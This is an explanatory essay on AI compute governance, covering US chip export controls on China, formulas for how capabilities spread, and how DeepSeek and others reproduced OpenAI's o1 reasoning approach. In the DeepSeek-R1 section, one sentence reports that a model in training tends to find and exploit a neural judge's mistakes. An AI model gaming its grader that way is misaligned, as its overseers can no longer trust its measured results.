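That kind of control lasts only while the weights stay secret and training remains expensive. In 2022 Stability AI opened its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to users online while still withholding the weights. Someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Training costs fall more slowly than weights can leak, but the compute for OPT-175B cost about an eighth as much as the compute for GPT-3 had two years earlier.

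Cottier expected the leading laboratories to publish less, and OpenAI did withhold most technical details of GPT-4 in 2023. But he thought anyone trying to limit who could build such models should focus on compute, because developers would still need a lot of it and governments could control it more easily than ideas. By the time his study appeared, the United States had begun to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

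## Controlling chips instead of ideas, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers could still read published papers and hire engineers, but the rules were meant to deny them the hardware for the largest training runs. Secrecy about methods had rarely held rivals back for more than a few years, and supporters of the controls hoped hardware would be easier to contain.

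### Why chips are easier to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the other inputs to AI systems, namely data, algorithms and skilled people, and concludes that compute is the easiest of the four for governments to control.

A large training cluster is hard to hide. One with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the data centre around it may cover several football fields. Satellite images can reveal the building, though not what the computers inside are doing. A government could try to hide a data centre by building it underground, probably at considerable extra cost.

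Chips are also easy to withhold, because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, and computing power that one customer is using is not available to another. But any number of people can copy a published method at once. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, a cipher that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described in 1977 and that the American government tried and failed to restrict.

A regulator can count a company's chips, look up their speed and estimate how large a model the company could train. Research skill is much harder to measure. There are also very few firms that can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them, and it prints their extremely fine circuits with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia has more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre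 graphics processors.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and algorithms high on none. Trained models are concentrated in few hands but hard to detect or count. These ratings are judgements, but they fit the case of GCHQ, which could not know that academics were about to find the same mathematics.

Controlling chips works best before a model has been trained. Running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, so someone who obtains the weights can easily escape notice. Sastry and colleagues therefore want governments to watch training as well as use. They discuss several measures, including an international register of chips, rules requiring cloud companies to check their customers and report the largest ones, and hardware that limits how many chips can work together. The 19 contributors disagree widely about which measures would be desirable.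 They also warn that such controls could threaten privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power, and that better chips and algorithms would make the controls less effective over time.

### How a capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe that last problem with a short formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h converts money into computing operations and depends on the price and speed of chips. The function f_a converts operations into performance, p, such as accuracy on a test, and depends on the training method. Both functions improve over time. Training a program to classify the images in a standard collection with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

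Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. The same improvement causes both, so a new training method that lets a small company match last year's best model also lets the largest company train a better model than it could before.

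Suppose models gain some capability only above a certain level of performance. The biggest spender reaches that level first, followed by a medium-sized company and then an individual. By then the biggest spender has moved on to other capabilities. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread in the same way. Governments would then need to watch only a few developers at first, and would have a limited time to prepare before many others caught up. The leading developers could use that time to build defences with their stronger models, for example by finding and fixing software flaws. This may not work in biology, because even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model had helped to design.

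The leaders do not always keep their advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that more compute could add almost nothing, so others caught up. But in a contest such as financial trading, where a slightly faster program can take most of the profit, a tiny lead may remain valuable. Some capabilities don't require much compute. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute that GPT-3 did, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

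The following worked example, which is not from Pilz and colleagues, turns the access effect into a delay. Suppose that the cost of training a model with a given capability falls g-fold every year, and that the leader can only just afford it today. A follower has a tenth of the leader's budget, and neither budget changes. The follower must wait until the cost has fallen to a tenth, which takes t years, where g^t = 10. Therefore

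t = ln 10 / ln g

For a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget, ln 100 replaces ln 10, which doubles the wait.

| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Delay with a tenth of the budget | Delay with a hundredth | Extra delay if the follower's compute is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8 months |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5 months |
| 30-fold | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 2 months |

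Because the delay depends on a logarithm, even a very large difference in budget produces a fairly modest delay. The last column shows what a government might gain from a control that halved its rival's compute.

Several estimates of g fall between 3 and 4. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* uses a finding by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result 2.8-fold each year, equivalent to halving it every eight months. It multiplies this by an estimated 1.36-fold annual increase in computing per dollar from better chips, which gives 3.8. The cost of the image classifier also fell about 3.8-fold a year. Mosaic, an AI company, claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of what training had cost two years earlier, which implies a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

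A g of 6 is closer to the result from Mertens and colleagues, who found a 50-fold fall in the compute needed to reach one modest score. If that fall took the whole two and a half years their data cover, the compute needed fell about fivefold a year, before any saving from cheaper chips. A g of 30 is far above all these estimates and only shows what an extreme rate would imply.

All of these figures are uncertain. The image classifier does one narrow task, Mosaic was describing its own product, and Mertens and colleagues' result is for one score on one benchmark. The value of g may also depend on the size of the training run. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites work suggesting that many new methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones. If so, small developers would wait longer than the table suggests.

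The example also assumes that the leader's budget stays constant, but the same paper estimates that leading developers have roughly tripled their spending on training compute every year. If g were 3.8 and a follower's budget stayed the same, the follower would take about ten months longer to match each year's new models than it took to match the previous year's.

The formula also suggests that freezing a rival's chip technology would do less than one might expect. If a country were stuck with today's chips but still learned new training methods, its g would fall from 3.8 to 2.8. A developer there with a tenth of the leader's budget would then be 2.2 years behind instead of 1.7. With better chips but no better methods, it would be 7.5 years behind. This second case is unrealistic, because followers also invent methods and hear about other people's. But it suggests that followers still catch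 up mostly through ideas, and that chip controls have to work mainly by reducing how much hardware a rival has.

### American controls on China

The October 2022 rules covered advanced chips, and the United States also restricted the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for China that fell just below the limits, and a year later the Commerce Department extended the limits to cover those chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing scheme for chip exports worldwide, but the government never enforced it.

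Chinese companies could also use chips without importing them. A developer in Beijing can send its work over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia and get a trained model back. Southeast Asian data centres rented out more and more capacity this way after October 2022, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row*. American rules governed shipping chips but did not stop foreign customers from renting time on them. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend the controls to remote access, and the House of Representatives passed it.

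Sastry and colleagues had argued that the owner of a chip can always exclude other users. But the owner may not want to exclude a paying customer. To control rented chips, a government has to find out who the customers are and persuade or compel data centres in other countries to turn some of them away.

In December 2025 President Trump partly reversed the policy. After meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, he said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that the Commerce Department set in January 2026. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number that went to American customers, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the government would collect a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the country.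 The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, two generations behind its current Rubin chips, and Washington never approved sales of Blackwell, the generation in between.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States had licensed each company to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

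By then the Chinese government was restricting H200 sales more than the American government was. It wanted technology companies to use Chinese processors and restricted imports. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason.

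American officials also found it hard to judge who was buying the chips. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* describes a New York Times investigation into New Matrix, a company that the Commerce Department had cleared to buy H200s. Reporters visited its listed address near Beijing and found no sign of activity. Corporate records linked its owners to a private equity firm under American restrictions, and two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front. A register of chips would try to track shipments to unknown owners, which are harder to detect than a large data centre.

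### The remote-access rule

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on renting computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country, or to a foreign subsidiary of one. The rule also covers access through an intermediary. A data centre that already has the chips will need American permission if it later starts serving such a customer.

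The threshold is 12 million units on a scale that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or less than 4% of the 20,000-chip cluster that Sastry and colleagues used as an example. Data centres that share work count as one. Companies might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers, but training a single large model that way is difficult. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that chip controls in general would be harder to enforce if such training became practical.

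Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, though American companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures.

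The rule followed a dispute about enforcement. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It says it complies with American export rules. According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four government agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department had not done so. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

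### Effects on Chinese developers

Rented chips had become a substantial part of China's supply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of the country's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia expected to sell the chips elsewhere.

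If the rule eliminated all the rented capacity and Chinese companies replaced none of it, they would lose a quarter of their compute. By the lag formula, that loss would delay them by about three months at a g of 3, or two months at a g of 6. This estimate may understate the effect on the strongest models, because a large training run needs thousands of fast chips in one place, and a foreign data centre may be one of the few places where a Chinese developer can get them. It may also overstate the effect, because companies could move less important work off their best chips.

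Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to export to China. If he is right, four years of controls had not stopped some of China's best-known developers from using the chips Washington most wanted to deny them. But Singh's account of the claim includes no supporting evidence, and the companies could have rented the chips abroad rather than smuggling them.

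The controls may still have had a large effect. Chinese developers might have trained stronger models, or served many more users, if they had been able to buy as many chips as they wanted, but nobody can observe that alternative. The H200 sales aren't a good test either, because China had largely refused delivery of the chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise told TechCrunch. Beijing might have accepted a short-term shortage to help its own chipmakers grow, or its companies might already have had better chips abroad. If the controls have sped up the growth of China's chip industry, they may eventually leave the United States with less control over supply than it had in 2022.

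### Whether small budgets catch up

Even a control that works perfectly leaves open how much a compute advantage will matter in the long run. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it will matter less and less. They start from a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to language models:

L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and C is the number of operations used to train it. More compute reduces the first term, but by less and less. The loss can't fall below the second term, 1.7, however much compute is used, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

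Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who start with the same $1,000 budget, enough for about 10^20 operations. One never spends more, while the other increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year. Better chips and methods help both equally, so each dollar achieves about 3.9 times as much each year as it did the year before.

With these numbers, both models start with a loss of 2.55. The gap between them grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the leader is spending around 70 times as much as the small developer, and then begins to shrink. After ten years the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but its loss is 1.71 and the small developer's is 1.80, a gap of 0.09. The leader has nearly reached the floor, and the small developer is approaching it more slowly. The timing depends heavily on the formula. With an older estimate of how loss falls with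 compute, Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap peaks after about ten years.

People who only want to run a model should catch up even faster. If running costs fall tenfold, the same money will run a model ten times as large, and training that model efficiently takes about 100 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume that running costs fall ninefold a year, the slowest of several estimates. But someone else must first train the larger model and make it available.

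Gundlach and colleagues collected mixed evidence. On MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test that Mertens and colleagues also used, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text) had moved much closer to the best models. But the gap between small models of a fixed size and the best models seemed to be steady or widening, although Gundlach and colleagues considered the data inconclusive.

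Their argument is strongest for models that learn to imitate human text, because a model can imitate text only up to a limit. They were unsure whether it would hold for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, as AlphaGo Zero did. They also noted that models with similar loss can differ greatly in ability. For example, arithmetic makes up very little of the text on the internet, so learning to add hardly improves a model's average prediction.

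If the argument is right, limiting total compute will not be enough to keep advanced capabilities from spreading. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that governments would have to monitor far more systems, or else regulate data, algorithms and research. Regulating those would bring back all the difficulties of controlling ideas. They also describe a "governance window", when a few large developers are well ahead and could work out safety measures before everyone else catches up. Those developers would also have a great deal of power during that time.

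All three also worked on *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, published a year later. That paper limits the conclusion, because whether small developers catch up depends on the performance measure used. It proves that if a measure has an upper limit and never falls as compute increases, the gap between a fast-growing and a slow-growing developer must eventually close. Test scores, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, are one example.

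Many useful measures have no such limit. The paper gives the example of two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the AI's work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks. Once a cheap model makes almost none, this engineer gains little from a better one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will always benefit from a model that can manage a longer one.

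The paper applies this to data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks models can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. The paper assumes that this length doubles every seven months for the leading models. A developer that had matched GPT-4 in March 2023 and never increased its budget would follow the same path at about 55 per cent of the speed.

Under these assumptions, four years after GPT-4 the leader's model could handle tasks about 9 times as long as the small developer's could, and after eight years about 70 times as long. But on tasks that take a person one hour, the leader's advantage in success rate would fall from about 33 percentage points to 7 over the first four years. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* presents its curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts. They show that the same trend in compute can produce a widening gap on one measure and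 a closing gap on another.

The paper also finds that, for a measure without a limit, a lead lasts if the measure grows at least as fast as log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If it grows more slowly, the gap closes. Both results assume that the growth is reasonably regular. Suppose that one developer's compute grows 11-fold a year and another's fourfold. The logarithms of both grow in a straight line, so the ratio between them settles at a constant. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so a measure that grows like log log C leaves a permanent gap of fixed size. Since log log C grows extremely slowly, most measures that can rise without limit will favour the larger developer.

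In chess, both views are correct. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so beating people no longer requires a large computer. But the strongest programs may keep improving for a long time, and someone who wants to beat other programs will still pay for more compute.

Some harms depend on reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a beginner through the key steps of making a weapon. Chip controls can delay a rival from reaching that level but cannot prevent it, as long as the rival's chips and methods keep improving. Other advantages have no obvious limit, such as how many computers an attacker can break into or how quickly it can adapt when defenders respond. In these areas, a country that keeps more compute than its rivals may keep its lead even after they match its current abilities.

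## Unpublished methods: from GPT-4 to the reasoning models, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI had published the design and training settings of GPT-3, but from 2023 it kept most such details of its leading models secret. Even rivals with plenty of chips had to work out its methods from its announcements, its finished products and their own research.

### GPT-4's missing details

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a transformer that was first trained to predict text from public and licensed sources, then refined using people's judgements of its answers. The report gives no further details about the model's size, hardware, compute, training data or training method.

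OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding details of GPT-4's training, competition and the safety implications of large models, but didn't say how much each had counted. Outsiders can't easily tell, because withholding the details serves both. OpenAI had promised to reconsider its decision about GPT-2, but with GPT-4 it promised only to show further details to selected outsiders, who would advise it on how to weigh the two concerns against the scientific value of openness.

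People began guessing at GPT-4's design as soon as OpenAI published its report. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), an overview that appeared the same month, criticized the report for omitting almost everything a reader would need to understand the design. It calculated that a conventional network of the size under discussion would have needed about 60 times as much text as was available when OpenAI trained GPT-3. It therefore suggested that GPT-4 was closer to a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, but readers of OpenAI's report could not check this.

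Rivals could build comparable models without knowing how OpenAI had made GPT-4, which was still secret in December 2024, less than two years after GPT-4's report. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 75.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, against 72.6 per cent for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of GPT-4's successors, though it did worse than GPT-4o on a test of factual knowledge. DeepSeek published both the design and the weights, so anyone could read about another way to build such a model.

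### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. The model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, trying out approaches and correcting its mistakes. OpenAI showed users only a summary of these steps, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals could have trained their own models on the full text.

OpenAI was less guarded about the general approach. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) collected what the company had disclosed. OpenAI had named reinforcement learning as the main technique, which means it rewarded the model for good answers instead of having it copy examples. It had also reported that o1's results kept improving with more of this training and with more computation on each answer. Its announcement of o1 included samples of the model's reasoning about a cipher,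 a programming task and a chemistry question.

Zeng and his co-authors, at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, identified six habits in these samples, such as splitting a problem into parts and checking a result. They drew up a plan for reproducing o1, in which a developer would start with a model that already had such habits, decide how to reward it, use search to find good solutions, and train the model on the results. They believed o1 did its thinking by searching, and cited the success of AlphaGo Zero's tree search.

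Zeng and colleagues also worried that a single reward at the end of a long solution would carry too little information, because a model could not learn from it which step had gone wrong. They therefore discussed rewarding intermediate steps too. Both ideas were plausible, but they made the job look harder than it was. A month later DeepSeek matched o1 on several tests without using either.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

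*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) described two reasoning models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a version of V3 trained only to predict text.

The model receives a question and an instruction to write its reasoning before its final answer, then produces 16 separate attempts. A program checks each attempt. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it runs the code on a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. There is a second reward for following the required layout, but none for the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek left out proof problems because a program cannot easily check a proof. It also avoided using another neural network to judge reasoning tasks, because a model in training tends to find and exploit the judge's mistakes.

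The next step compares the attempts with one another. Each receives a score, called its advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from all the attempts at the same question. Suppose that there are only four attempts and one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The advantages are:

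- the right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73
- each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Training then adjusts the weights to make the text of the right attempt more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all four attempts earn the layout reward, it makes no difference, because it raises every reward and the mean by the same amount. A rarer success gets a larger advantage, which would be 3.87 if one attempt in 16 were right. If all the attempts were right, or all wrong, the rewards would not differ and the model would learn nothing from the question, so the method needs problems that the model can solve some of the time.

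Two restraints keep the model from changing too abruptly. One limits how much credit a single update can give for making a piece of text more or less likely. The other penalises the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. When DeepSeek trained R1, it found that setting the first limit too tight wasted much of the learning signal, while setting it too loose could make training unstable. DeepSeek published the value it used, along with the learning rate and other settings, so anyone reproducing the work had less to guess than Facebook's team had when it rebuilt AlphaGo Zero.

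DeepSeek calls the procedure group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The established alternative trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished answer, much as AlphaGo Zero's value output did for games of Go. This is difficult for long reasoning, because the model may later take back what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computation that the second network would need. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, the older procedure did much worse with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO therefore reduced the memory, computation and tuning that training required, but a developer could probably have reached a similar result without it.

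### Scores and cost

DeepSeek ran the loop for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, making more than five million attempts in total. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7 per cent. The model also began to write longer answers, though the training did not reward length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

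DeepSeek presented these habits as the model's own discovery, but it also pointed to V3's training text as an explanation. That text included a great deal of mathematics and code, with many examples of people reasoning through problems, so the base model could already produce some good solutions. Reinforcement learning made them more frequent. A developer with a weaker base model would have had fewer successes to reward.

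R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. To make the finished product, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, which people and another model had edited. This training lowered the AIME score to 59.0 per cent. Further reinforcement learning brought it back up. DeepSeek then went back to the base model and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions written by its own intermediate model. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

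| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1, December 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

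The V3 in this table is the finished chat model, so it does better on AIME than the base model R1-Zero started from. Developers in mainland China could not easily use o1, so DeepSeek took its scores from OpenAI's own reports. The testing conditions may therefore have differed. R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and programming contests, where a program can check the answer, but clearly behind in factual knowledge, which this training does little to add.

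The reinforcement learning and the preparation of examples took 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, *DeepSeek-R1* gives the cost as $294,000. That covers only the last stage and leaves out salaries, trial runs on a smaller model and the base model itself, whose final training run DeepSeek had put at about $5.6 million. DeepSeek has also been accused of training on American models' outputs, which would have saved it further work. Still, a company that already had a strong base model could apparently add o1's main ability for about a twentieth of the cost of the base model's final training run.

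### Why tree search did not help

DeepSeek had also tried tree search, modeled on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It divided answers into smaller parts and had the program search among possible continuations, using a value model to estimate which were promising. DeepSeek reported that text can be continued in vastly more ways than a game, and that when it capped the number of continuations at each point, the search tended to settle on mediocre solutions. It also reported that the value model was hard to train because it had to evaluate fragments of reasoning.

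Search could still improve a finished model's answers, given a good value model, but DeepSeek could not get AlphaGo Zero's self-improving training loop to work. The company added that its failure did not show that others would fail. The clear final result did carry over from Go. A program can mark answers in mathematics and programming right or wrong as reliably as it can score a finished game of Go, and R1-Zero learned only from those marks.

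### Kimi k1.5 and the smaller rebuilds

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published *Kimi k1.5* (2025) in the same week as DeepSeek's paper. Like DeepSeek, it trained a language model by reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, without tree search, a value network or rewards for intermediate steps. Moonshot reported a score of 77.5 per cent on AIME, about two points below R1's. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, an article comparing the two models, credits o1 with pioneering the approach.

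With two recipes in print and R1's weights free to download, many smaller groups joined in during 2025. One project, DeepScaleR, cited in *RLVE* (2025), claimed in its title that a model with 1.5 billion parameters surpassed the preview version of o1. The claim concerns mathematics, and the project started from a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, so it inherited much of its skill. Others started from ordinary base models, as R1-Zero had. They include Open-Reasoner-Zero, cited in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), and SimpleRL-Zoo, which applied the method to a range of open models. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) cites both SimpleRL-Zoo and DAPO, an open-source training system.

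These projects show how widely the method spread, but not how many groups reached the frontier. A small model that solves competition problems may be poor at almost everything else. Each group also started from an open base model, so someone else had already paid most of the cost.

### What the news about o1 was worth

OpenAI did not publish o1's training method, so nobody outside the company can say whether DeepSeek trained R1 the same way. DeepSeek and Moonshot matched the capability, perhaps by a different method, and announced their models about four months after the o1 preview. OpenAI's real lead was longer, because it had o1 working for some time before announcing it.

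Both companies had earlier research to build on in September 2024. DeepSeek had published GRPO earlier that year, and researchers had been trying reinforcement learning on language models for some time. But *Kimi k1.5* notes that earlier published work of this kind had not produced competitive results. A laboratory deciding in August whether to spend heavily on the idea would have found mostly discouraging papers. A month later, it knew that OpenAI had succeeded and that results had kept improving with more training. Google and DeepMind had received the same kind of assurance from GPT-3 four years earlier.

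The announcement was less useful to readers who drew the wrong conclusions from it, and those who planned to build a tree search may have done so. The mistake was probably not expensive, because grading only the final answer is the simplest scheme a developer could try, and DeepSeek could test its approach on a smaller model before using it on its largest.

The method might have spread at about this time anyway. If reinforcement learning works only on a base model that already solves some of the problems, then earlier results may have been disappointing because the models were weaker, and several laboratories would have reached the threshold at about the same time. Alibaba's Qwen team had also released a preview of an open reasoning model, QwQ, before the end of 2024. But three developers followed o1 so closely that the news probably made some difference.

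### Measuring the "secret sauce"

R1 is one case, and DeepSeek may have been unusually capable. Mertens and colleagues looked for the effect of private methods across the 809 language models in their study. For each model they fitted the equation

ln( y / (1 − y) ) = constant + 0.79 · log C + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for lucky guesses, C is its training compute, and the logarithm is base 10. The expression on the left, called the log-odds of the score, stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where progress is harder to see in the raw figures. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score from 30 to 49 per cent, or from 80 to 90.

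The period term measures the effect of methods that everyone had come to use, and the developer term measures whatever made one organisation's models better than those of small developers with the same compute. Dividing either term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. The term for the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.69, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute for the same score. DeepSeek's developer term converts to a multiple of only 2.3. Microsoft's and Nvidia's each convert to about 61, and both companies' models in the study were mostly small.

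The next table breaks down two changes by source, in log-odds. The first column tracks the best score, which rose from 30.2 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second tracks the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 per cent.

| Source of the change | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
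| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Among the top models, the extra compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models. Compute explains 77 per cent of Llama 2's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's, hence the study's headline figure of 80 to 90 per cent. For the small models, private and shared methods contributed roughly equally to offsetting the 50-fold cut in compute.

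### How far to trust the result

The frontier figure depends heavily on GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has not said how much compute that model used. Mertens and colleagues took an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai and acknowledged that such estimates are very uncertain. They repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from such estimates, which left DeepSeek V3 as the best model, and found that compute was still the largest source of improvement.

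That check is less reliable than it looks. Its four components add up to 1.2, but the table gives a total of 2.5 and the scores imply 1.8. The compute figure for V3 also appears to count all 671 billion parameters, though only 37 billion are active for each token, which would make it about 18 times too high. With the lower figure and the same coefficient, compute would explain only about 0.5 of the 1.8. Most of the improvement from Llama 2 to V3 would then have come from better methods, which DeepSeek had published. This is only a rough estimate, because rerunning the regression with corrected figures might also change the coefficient.

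The developer terms are also hard to interpret. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the last of the small models in the table, by cutting down a larger model and retraining what remained with the original as its teacher. Its low compute figure leaves out most of the work that went into it. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers is about tenfold, but a rough 95 per cent range runs from a fifth to more than 500 times. The figures for Anthropic and xAI are almost as uncertain. The study therefore provides little evidence about the private methods of these three companies, which may have the most to hide.

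Compute, date and developer leave 47 per cent of the variation among the 809 models unexplained. Even within one major company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got about 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. If a company had a secret technique that reliably improved everything it trained, its models ought to be more alike than that. Some of the spread must come from models built for different purposes, and some from luck. Methods mattered more on the mathematics benchmark, where shared progress was worth a factor of 11.

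The study covers releases up to March 2025 but excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, because they use extra compute on each answer that the data do not record. This is perhaps its most important limitation for the period since 2024. When these models were included, training compute mattered less to frontier progress but was still the largest factor.

R1 shows what this omission can hide. DeepSeek reports an MMLU-Pro score of 84.0 per cent for R1, or 82.2 after the study's adjustment for guessing, which is only 2.4 points below GPT-4.5. Yet by the study's figures, R1's base model used about a sixtieth of GPT-4.5's training compute. R1 needs more computation for each answer, but a method that OpenAI had kept secret in September, and that anyone could read about in January, still made up for a great deal of training compute.

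### The case for guarding methods

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for much tighter secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. Developers were running short of new text to train on, and he expected the next large gains to come from unpublished methods that would let models learn in other ways. If American laboratories could protect such methods, he thought, the advantage might equal having 10 to 100 times as much compute, but he considered their security far too weak to do so. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly said that some secrets worth $100 million came down to a few lines of code.

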